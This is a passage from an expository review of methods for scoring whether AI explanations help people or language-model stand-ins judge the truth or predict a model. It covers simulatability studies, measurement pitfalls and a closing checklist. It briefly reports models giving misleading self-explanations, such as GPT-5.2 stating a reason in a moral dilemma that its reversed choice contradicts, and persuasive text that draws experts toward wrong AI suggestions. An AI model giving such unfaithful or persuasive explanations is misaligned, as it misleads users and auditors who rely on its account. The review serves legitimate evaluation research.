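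The fourth score is the distance to the model. Suppose the model gave the diagnoses 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and write mᵢ for these probabilities. The divergence of the model's distribution from the doctor's later report is

m₁ ln(m₁/q₁) + m₂ ln(m₂/q₂) + m₃ ln(m₃/q₃),

and replacing q with p gives the distance before the explanation. It grows from 0.554 to 0.914. If the first diagnosis is true, the explanation has helped with the truth and failed as an account of the model. If the model had given only a verdict, "the second diagnosis", the researchers could use the log loss on that verdict instead, which rises by 0.405.

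This reading depends on what the doctor was asked. If she was predicting the model's output, the growing distance means that she understands the model less well. If she was giving her own diagnosis, it means only that she disagrees with the model more. Researchers who want both scores therefore have to ask both questions.

### Averages and baselines

The average gain in log loss is closely related to a measure from information theory. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) define the informativeness of an explanation as the fall in expected log loss when a predictor receives the explanation instead of random noise. They applied this measure to a task where each label records whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

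Zhu and Rudzicz's baseline predictor has not seen the sentences, so an explanation gets credit for everything it repeats from them. A doctor's first report already reflects the scan, so an explanation that only describes the visible shadow could score well by their measure while adding nothing to her diagnosis. ChatGPT also wrote some of their explanations from a prompt that stated the label, and those could have scored well just by restating it.

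Kim and colleagues compared each person's stated belief with what that person should have concluded from the new evidence, given their own earlier belief, rather than with the truth or a model's output. Suppose someone's earlier belief about the share of care-home residents with dementia is equivalent to having seen one case among ten residents, and they then see a survey that found 420 cases among 1,000. By Bayes' rule, their new belief should be equivalent to having seen 421 cases among 1,010. The score is the divergence between this ideal belief and the one they state.

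In an experiment with 4,800 people, two thirds gave a belief both before and after seeing survey data. Some participants also saw a graph of their own ideal belief before they answered. When the data came from a survey of 158 people about dementia, a random participant who saw the graph had about a 59% chance of coming closer to the ideal than a random participant who saw only the survey result and its margin of error. This advantage is modest, given that the graph showed the right answer. When the data came from a survey of 5,208 people about abortion, the graph made no reliable difference, perhaps because people suspected that someone had manipulated the data. Such distrust is a good reason to change a belief by less than the formula prescribes.

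This target suits surveys, where anyone can calculate how much the data should change a probability. It is harder to apply to AI explanations, because researchers seldom know how much more likely a given explanation is when the diagnosis is right than when it is wrong.

### How much could an explanation add?

A measured gain is hard to interpret without knowing how large it could have been. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) provides a framework for calculating that limit. The framework defines a decision by the possible actions, the possible states of the world, a score for each combination of action and state, and the probability of each state beforehand. The researchers then compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows how often every combination of evidence and state occurs and always chooses the action with the best expected score.

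In this example, which uses invented figures, the task is to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the reviews are fake, and the score is the share of correct answers.

- **Best attainable value.** The ideal reasoner is right 50% of the time without reading the reviews and 90% of the time after reading them. The difference is 40 percentage points.
- **Value beyond what people already know.** People are right 60% of the time on their own. If the ideal reasoner had only their answers to go on, it would also be right 60% of the time, which leaves 30 points. (If people were right only 40% of the time, it would reverse their answers and still reach 60%.)
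- **Measured effect.** With an explanation, people are right 65% of the time. The effect is five points, or a sixth of what was left to gain.

The best attainable value does not depend on the explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can do much for people who already use the base rate sensibly, and the researchers can skip the experiment. They need only a pilot study without explanations to find the value beyond what people already know.

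The framework also applies to probabilities if a proper scoring rule replaces the score for actions. The two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same explanation. In the three-diagnosis case, a doctor who treats the first condition whenever its probability exceeds 33% would have treated it both before and after the explanation, so the explanation improved her log loss but had no value for her decision. A doctor with a threshold of 60% would have changed the treatment because of the explanation. When the threshold is unknown, Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis over the range of possible thresholds and reporting the worst result.

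In a medical example, the researchers scored a biopsy as 1 if the patient was ill and 0 if not, and no biopsy as 0.5. Hospital data gave a best attainable value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any evidence. The value beyond existing human decisions was also about 0.12, which would mean those decisions carried almost no useful information. However, the researchers inferred the decisions from written X-ray reports with a fixed rule, rather than using decisions made by doctors, and used blood tests to determine who was ill.

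### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for the ideal reasoner if a program computes it from the model's input and prediction. Write x for the input, ŷ for the prediction, z for the explanation and s for the true state. Once x and ŷ are known, z can have only one value, so seeing it rules nothing out:

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

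With the same beliefs, the reasoner chooses the same action and expects the same score. The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without knowing the state, the produced signal cannot be worth more than the original. Here anyone with x and ŷ can produce z, and anyone with all three can ignore z, so x and ŷ are worth as much without z as with it. By the same argument, the prediction adds no value for an ideal reasoner who already has all of the model's input.

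An answer sheet is likewise redundant for someone who can do all the sums. Explanations may still benefit people, but only by helping them use evidence they already had. Guo and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. Someone who reads the evidence poorly may find it easier to learn how the explanation relates to the truth than how thousands of pixels do. Someone who reads it well but chooses carelessly may use the explanation to judge whether to trust the prediction. A person who knows nothing about the subject or the model can do neither, and needs to be told how likely the prediction is to be right.

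The proof has two conditions that real studies may not meet. First, the reasoner must see everything that went into the explanation. A doctor who has not seen the patient's blood tests does not meet this condition and can learn from an explanation that mentions them. Second, the reasoner must know how the evidence relates to the thing being judged, which people usually do not when they are judging the model's future behaviour. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that whether an explanation is informative depends on what the reader already knew about the model. A reader who knows that a model adds up weighted features can work out from a list of the weights what it will do in every case. But if the model could have any form, the weights that describe it near one patient may give no information about what it will do for the next.

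### Fake reviews and sentiment

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments in which an AI system helped people classify text. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake in one experiment and whether reviews of books and beer were positive in the other. The table gives the measured effects for five kinds of explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
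|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on the most influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Highlights on random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Reasons for the likelier label | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Reasons for both labels | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for the likelier label | −1 | −2 to 0 |
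| Beer reviews | Reasons for both labels | −2 | −3 to −1 |

The sentiment experiment also included explanations written by experts and a version that switched between one label and two. Their effects lay between −1 and +1 points.

The framework explains the contrast. People were bad at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided answers captured only about a fifth of the best attainable value, which left a lot of room for help. On the sentiment task, nearly all of the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what was already in people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues conclude that the framework would have predicted the failure before anyone ran the experiment. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, and a prediction made in advance would be more convincing.

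Random highlights produced a gain of seven points, and the interval for that gain overlaps heavily with the one for genuine highlights. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the content of the explanations, such as reading more carefully when words are marked. Without the random highlights as a control, researchers would have attributed all ten points to the choice of words.

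The attainable values are also less reliable than the measured effects. With long texts or images, almost every case is unique, so an ideal reasoner fitted to the data would appear to know every answer. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases before the calculation, but the result then depends on how they group them.

In a third demonstration, the "state of the world" was whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations described features found inside the model by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns. A language model acted as the auditor. Its accuracy did not change with one or two features and rose by four points with five. The attainable value stopped growing after three features, so the auditor was failing to use information it already had.

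### Predicting the model: simulatability

Simulatability is how well a person, or a stand-in for one, can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. In most recent studies, the predictor sees a question and the model's answer, with or without the model's explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a related question. The explanation cannot simply give away that answer, because it explains the answer to the first question.

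The best evidence in favour of language models' explanations of themselves comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most were short descriptions of people, for example a patient who may have heart disease, and the second case in a pair differed from the first in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answers. The researchers measured the normalised simulatability gain,

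(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 points out of 20, or 25%.

Every model's explanations improved predictions, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. The gain averaged 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. It cannot reach 100% because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% when using the model's explanations.

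Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its stated reason was a preference for not intervening. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. An average gain can hide such cases, which may matter most to an auditor.

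### Does the explanation describe the model or the task?

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the replacement explanations still produced about 90% as much gain, so most of what the predictors learned was how a capable model would probably reason about the case.

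Hong and Roth (2026) found something similar in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, which used questions about short passages of text. Three small language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, and GPT-5-mini predicted the second answer in each pair. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
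|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Influential text, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

A plain template that quoted the most influential sentence beat the fluent version by a wide margin, so readability is a poor guide to usefulness. The reasoning written before the answer did best, but much of its benefit came from information about the task. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's own answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other two models' answers.

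Predictors may also solve the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier's behaviour. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how text classifiers would label new examples. They chose examples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets the predictors scored above 70% without seeing any explanation or past example of the classifier's behaviour. They seem to have worked out the labels themselves and made some of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed their answers only a little. The gains were clearest for easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder.

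### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues report the main evidence against current explanation tools. They looked for surprising behaviour in real conversations with language models, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, apparently because two parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. They turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by at most 15.

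Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and gave the probability that the claim was true, with and without each of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved its predictions overall, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' output often mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6% of the true claims the researchers checked. The tools' output improved some predictions but made about as many worse.

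This does not directly contradict Mayne and colleagues, because the tools are not the models' own explanations. The tasks also differ. An explanation that names a patient's important features is easy to apply to another patient who differs in two of them, but few people would guess that a parameter's name could spoil a calculation. Results from easy settings may not carry over to harder ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts in which one method gained 35 points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt and two points on more general questions.

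The two papers disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two small models to predict the effects of edits, using data about itself and data about the other model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. When the researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with confident details that were often wrong. A test of two small models might not detect an advantage as small as the one Mayne and colleagues measured, so the question remains open.

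### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

Nearly all of these predictors were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people also predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, but with about 700 predictions in each round, that increase could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

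Strong language models gained about 15 percentage points on the same kind of task, and weak ones gained about 30. Part of this may reflect a greater willingness to answer, since the judges could decline to guess. On questions that people also answered, a language model's prediction matched the human one only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a language model is weak evidence that people will benefit.

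If Hong and Roth had collected probabilities, they could have measured whether the extra confidence did any harm. Suppose the participants had given their chosen answers a probability of 65% every time before the explanations and 85% afterwards. With the accuracy Hong and Roth measured, the Brier score per answer would have worsened from 0.238 to 0.279, and log loss from 0.67 to 0.80, although a study that counted only right answers would have found a small improvement.

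## Measurement errors that distort explanation scores

An explanation score compares the probabilities people report before and after they see an explanation, so anything else that changes those numbers can look like an effect of the explanation. Some errors come from the answer scale or the arithmetic and would appear even if nobody read the explanation. Others come from the way people react to any text that looks like a reason. A control group or a second calculation can usually reveal most of these errors.

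### Zeros and rounding

Log loss is infinite when an expert gives 0% to something that happens, so analysts usually replace zeros with a small number. Replacing 0 with 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61, and replacing it with 0.001 gives 6.91. If an expert says 0% before an explanation and 20% afterwards, and the event happens, the gain is 3.00 using 0.01 and 5.30 using 0.001. Even if the other 99 answers in the study do not change, this one answer produces an average gain of 0.03 or 0.05.

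If a result depends on a few zeros, it will change noticeably when the analyst replaces them with a different value. It is best to choose the replacement before seeing the data, repeat the calculation with other values, and report the Brier score too, since one answer can improve it by at most 1. The analyst may also be able to base the replacement on the response scale. The sliders that Fogliato and colleagues gave their veterinary radiologists moved in steps of 10%, so someone who believed the probability was 4% had to enter 0%. On such a scale, 2.5% is a more natural replacement than 0.1%, provided the expert touched the slider.

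Rounding matters most near the ends of the scale. A step from 5% to 10% changes the log-odds by 0.75, while a step from 50% to 55% changes them by only 0.20. If the event happens, the first step improves log loss by 0.69 and the second by 0.10. An expert who rounds to the nearest 5% and whose belief rises from 7.4% to 7.6% will report 5% and then 10%, and will seem to have learned a lot.

*Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020), a paper on testing people's expectations about their income, treats a rounded answer of 5% as anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. By the same logic, 10% means 7.5% to 12.5%, so the gain of 0.69 could be anything from 0 to 1.61.

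People differ in how they round, but each person is fairly consistent. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied answers from 2002 to 2014 in the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. About half of the respondents rounded more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and about 5% did the opposite. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in 5. Giustinelli and colleagues use a person's other answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds, then replace each answer with a range. Researchers who test explanations could do the same if each expert answers many questions.

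Rounding can hide an effect as well as create one. The average of three experts who round to the nearest ten can take only values 3.3 points apart, as *Surprisingly Rational* points out, so a small change in their beliefs may not show up.

### Answers that change without new information

People often give different answers when they hear the same question twice. If a report drifts from 50% to 60% for no reason, the divergence of the second report from the first is 0.020. A drift from 50% to 40% also gives 0.020, so random movements in opposite directions don't cancel when researchers average the divergences. If 50% was the right probability, either drift makes the expected log loss worse by 0.020. Noise therefore tends to produce a positive divergence without any improvement in log loss. Overreaction to a real explanation can produce the same pattern, so researchers can measure noise reliably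 only by showing some cases again with nothing added.

*Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people's answers change when they learn nothing. In a laboratory in Siena, 379 participants judged which of two possibilities was true, reporting a probability in each of ten rounds. Some read a story about thefts with two suspects, and others watched coloured balls being drawn from one of two urns. Everyone knew how likely each kind of clue was. On average, one round in four gave no useful information, and the researchers varied what people saw in those rounds.

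| What people saw in the useless rounds | How often they changed their answer | Average change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Story: a message that there was no new information | 61.7% | 5.1 |
| Urn: a white ball, equally likely from both urns | 63.6% | 10.3 |
| Story: a clue that named neither suspect | 76.3% | 14.2 |

The first row measures ordinary noise, including the effect of people reconsidering earlier clues. The third row shows that an irrelevant detail can move people almost three times as far. An explanation study whose only control is repeating cases without new text would subtract the five points and attribute the other nine to the explanation. It therefore also needs a control group that reads something irrelevant.

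Many participants who saw an irrelevant clue went back to exactly 50%, even if they had strongly favoured one suspect. This pattern best described 36.7% of the people who got irrelevant clues in the story and 8.9% of those who got the "no information" message. Their next answers usually continued from 50% rather than from the earlier probability, so the return to 50% was not just a slip. The researchers paid everyone by the quadratic rule in all three versions. That rule may have made 50% attractive, but it cannot explain why the versions differed.

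A meaningless text can look helpful if it makes experts reset to 50%. When an expert moves from 80% to 50%, the divergence is 0.223, and her log loss gets worse by 0.470 if she was right and better by 0.916 if she was wrong. The reset will therefore improve her average score if she is right less than 66% of the time when she says 80%. The improvement is real, but a note telling her to be less confident might have achieved the same. A cluster of second answers at exactly 50% is a reason to suspect that experts are resetting.

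Researchers also can't infer the cause of a change from its size. If experts change their estimates too much after an explanation, the explanation wasn't necessarily too persuasive. In an urn experiment by Gonzalez-Fernandez, people as a group appeared to give too much weight to new evidence and to neglect their earlier beliefs when the model included only those two biases. When the model also allowed for other biases, such as giving too much weight to a run of balls of one colour, only the neglect of earlier beliefs remained.

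Noise causes a further problem when researchers test an explanation only on cases that experts first judged badly. Suppose an expert believes the correct diagnosis is 70% likely in every case, but randomly enters 60% half the time and 80% the other half. Her average log loss is 0.367. If the researchers keep only the cases where she first entered 60%, her loss starts at 0.511 and falls to an average of about 0.367 when she answers again. This improvement of 0.144 is regression to the mean and would occur without any explanation.

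An analyst can recognise this problem because the cases the expert first judged well will get worse by about as much as the cases she first judged badly improve. Researchers who want hard cases can choose them by other experts' answers. They can also choose them by the expert's own first answers if they then show the explanation for a random half of the chosen cases and compare the two halves.

### Errors in converting, rescaling and averaging

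Suppose an expert raises her confidence in an answer from 4 to 5. If the analyst divides ratings by five, her probability rises from 80% to 100%. Her log loss then improves by 0.223 if the answer is correct and becomes infinite if it is wrong. If the analyst instead uses fitted probabilities of 70% and 80%, her log loss improves by 0.134 if the answer is correct and worsens by 0.405 if it is wrong.

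Even a well-fitted map from confidence ratings to probabilities can fail once people have read an explanation. Suppose that before the explanation, answers rated 3 are right 60% of the time and answers rated 4 are right 70% of the time. The explanation then makes people more confident but no more accurate, so that half of the answers now rated 4 would have been rated 3 before. Only 65% of the answers now rated 4 are right, but the old map still converts that rating to 70%.

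Something like this probably happened in the study by Hong and Roth, where confidence rose much more than accuracy. Unless the ratings were almost unrelated to accuracy to begin with, a map fitted to the first round would make the second-round probabilities too high. Comparing success rates at the same rating before and after the explanation reveals the problem. The remedy is to fit a separate map for each round, using cases that do not count towards the score, or to ask for probabilities directly.

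Normalisation can create a change of belief that the expert never expressed. Suppose she gives three exclusive options scores of 80, 50 and 20 before an explanation. The screen after the explanation shows a running total, so she leaves the first score at 80 and lowers the others to 15 and 5 to reach 100. Dividing by the total gives the first option a probability of 53% before the explanation and 80% after it. If that option is true, her log loss falls by 0.405.

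If the average totals differ between the two rounds, the gain may be due to measurement error. Researchers should show the running total in both rounds or in neither, publish the raw scores, and check whether the gain also appears among experts whose totals were close to 100 both times.

Another error is to average the experts' losses before an explanation but average their probabilities after it. Suppose one expert gives 90% to an event, another gives 10%, and the event happens. Their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. If the analyst first averages their probabilities to get 50%, the log loss is 0.693. The explanation would appear to reduce the loss by 0.511 even if nobody changed an answer.

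An explanation that brought both experts to 50% would produce the same gain for the individuals but none for the panel. Researchers should report both scores, because a hospital where each doctor decides alone needs the individual score, while a committee that pools its members' opinions needs the panel score.

### When the truth is uncertain

Scoring against the truth works only if the researchers know the truth. In the dog X-ray study, the radiologists whose votes were used as the truth had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Fogliato and colleagues chose images that caused disagreement, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

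A few wrong labels can hide a real benefit. Suppose an explanation raises the probability experts assign to findings that are present from 80% to 95%. Their log loss improves by 0.172 when the label is correct and worsens by 1.386 when the label wrongly marks the finding as absent. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the average improvement is only 0.016. If 12% are wrong, the average log loss worsens, so the explanation appears harmful even though it helped.

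Wrong labels can also inflate an explanation's score if the AI system and the panel make the same mistakes, because experts whom the explanation draws towards those mistakes will be marked correct. The risk is greater when the people who supply the labels have seen the system's output. In the dog study, radiologists who saw the AI tool's output from the start agreed with each other more than those who first answered alone (kappas of 0.55 and 0.49). They were partly agreeing with the tool, so their answers would be poor labels for testing it.

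The uncertainty mattered most where the tool had the most influence. Where the researchers expected disagreement, radiologists who saw the tool from the start reported 73% of the findings it flagged, while those who had answered before seeing it reported 64%. The two groups hardly differed on the other findings.

Researchers should therefore get labels from a panel that has not seen the system's output, and report results separately for cases where the panel mostly agreed. They can also score experts against the panel's vote share. If six of ten specialists on the panel saw pneumonia, an expert who says 60% gets the best possible score, whereas scoring against the majority vote would favor an answer of 100%.

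### Persuasion

An explanation that simply makes people agree with the AI system will get a good score if the system is usually right. Suppose it always raises the probability experts give the system's diagnosis from 60% to 80%. Their log loss improves by 0.288 when the diagnosis is right and worsens by 0.693 when it is wrong. In a test where the system is right 90% of the time, the average gain is 0.19, even though the explanation helped nobody spot an error. The gain falls to zero when the system is right about 71% of the time.

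Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each person judged 80 X-rays, each with an AI suggestion such as "pneumonia", and answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present. They saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a saliency map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20. The suggestion was right for 70% of the X-rays. Three radiologists had rated how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation can contain a lot of correct information even when the diagnosis is wrong, for instance if it accurately describes a shadow but attributes it to the wrong disease.

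Across all cases, the kind of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. But written explanations seem to have made people more likely to agree with a suggestion, whether it was right or wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were right less often than those who saw a map (by 6.2 percentage points) or both (by 7.3 points). When a wrong suggestion came with a relatively accurate written explanation, people were about 10% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. When the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, people who saw only the text did about six points better than those who saw a map or both, because they were more willing to agree.

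When the quality of a saliency map did not match that of the suggestion, accuracy was 4.9 points lower than with no explanation. The best results came from showing text and map together, when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones.

The participants' opinions reflected little of this. They ranked the written explanations highest on average, and thought the version with maps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although the same classifier had made all the suggestions. Because they answered in three categories, the study cannot show how far their probabilities moved, but it is still good evidence that an average score can hide opposite effects. A useful explanation should move experts towards the system's suggestion more when the system is right than when it is wrong.

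### Empty explanations

Researchers usually test the effect of text itself with "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no information. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used such explanations to teach chess tactics to online participants. After a mistake in a practice puzzle, one group saw only the recommended move. The other two groups also saw an explanation, which was empty for one ("This move is the most advantageous") and informative for the other ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Everyone then solved new puzzles without help. The scores below reward speed and few mistakes.

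| Explanation | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7.3% |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21.3% |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2.2% |

The three groups, given informative explanations, empty explanations or no explanation, were about equally satisfied, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference in what they learned. The group with empty explanations did best during practice and worst on the test. Informative explanations led to significantly better test scores than empty ones, but not significantly better than no explanation. Comparing informative explanations only with empty ones would therefore have made them look somewhat more useful than they were, so it is safer to include both controls.

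The evidence is limited because only 20 to 25 people per group remained after the researchers removed incomplete, very slow or error-filled attempts. Reading an explanation also interrupted play, which may have annoyed people.

Earlier results on empty explanations vary. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises one study in which they made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. Researchers therefore can't subtract a standard "placebo effect" from a published score. Each study has to measure its own, using empty explanations similar in length and tone to the real ones.

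### Language models that ignore the explanation

Researchers often replace human readers with language models because they are cheap, but this adds errors of its own. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models judge forecasts of a French household's electricity use, with and without fluent written explanations. In one of the five tasks, which was to judge the size of each forecast's error, the models were right 41.7% of the time when they had the data behind the explanation and 39.2% when they also had the explanation. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any task, but they raised the models' confidence across the study. A control with empty text suggested that this came from the presence of text and not its content. No people took part, so the study does not show that human readers would respond the same way.

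A language model asked to predict a text classifier's labels can also do well by solving the classification task itself, as seems to have happened in a study by Poché and colleagues. On several datasets, the language models reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any explanation, so explanations could add little. For a classifier that sorted short biographies by profession, one explanation method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", and another with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor". The language models predicted 71.2% of the labels correctly with either method. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

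Hiding the names of the categories prevents this shortcut but creates another. When Poché and colleagues replaced names like "surgeon" with labels like "Class_0", an "explanation" that only revealed which name belonged to which label outperformed all the real methods of the same kind, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked. These tests used language models with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger models might use explanations better, but they might also be better at solving the task without explanations.

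Test material can reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests from Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of features inside language models. In one kind of test, a language model reads a description and a snippet of text with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the description. The software that built the tests put an average of 3.6 marks on false snippets and 1.9 on genuine ones. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number on the false snippets, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over genuine and false snippets, compared with 83.8% for the language models, which had read the descriptions. On 500 new features, a similar rule without that information was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

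This does not show that the language models were counting marks, and Chen found no sign that they were. The scores may still rank descriptions correctly. But a score of 84% is weak evidence that a description is good if a rule that ignores the description can score higher.

Chen therefore proposes two conditions for treating a score as evidence about an explanation. The score must be higher than that of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and this advantage must disappear when the explanations are shuffled among the items. In one test that Chen built without such clues, a model's predictions of a feature's activity correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when the model read the right description and at 0.013 when it read a shuffled one. Researchers can also shuffle explanations in human studies, but they should swap them only between cases with the same AI output, because readers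 will otherwise notice the mismatch.

An explanation can look better when its reader, human or artificial, is weak, because a weak reader has more room to improve. The choice of questions has a similar effect. In Hong and Roth's study, people without explanations predicted the model's answers correctly between 36% and 82% of the time, depending on how the researchers wrote the follow-up questions. Reading an explanation changed their accuracy by anywhere from a loss of two percentage points to a gain of six. Much of that range could be chance, since there were 100 predictions for each type of question, but a published gain may still depend as much on the questions as on the explanation.

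### A checklist for published scores

1. **Target.** Did people judge the truth or predict the model, and did the researchers score them against the same thing? If they judged the truth, who supplied it, how often did those people agree, and had they seen the model's output?
2. **Controls.** How much did answers change when people saw a case again with nothing new, and when they read an empty or irrelevant text? The score should be clearly better than in both controls.
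3. **Choice of cases.** Did the researchers choose cases because the first answers were poor? If so, did a random half of those cases come without an explanation?
4. **The model's mistakes.** Does the paper report separate scores for right and wrong outputs, and is the share of wrong outputs close to what users will meet?
5. **Zeros and rounding.** Does the gain survive a different replacement for zeros, a switch to the Brier score, and treating each answer as a range?
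6. **Conversion.** If people gave ratings, did the researchers check what each rating meant both before and after the explanation?
7. **Totals and averages.** Did the raw totals stay similar, and did the researchers average answers at the same stage in both rounds?
8. **Stand-ins.** If a language model was the reader, did it beat the best rule that ignores the explanation, and did its advantage disappear with shuffled explanations? Did the researchers find a similar gain among people?
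9. **Raw data.** Can readers download the individual answers? Without them, nobody else can check most of the points above.
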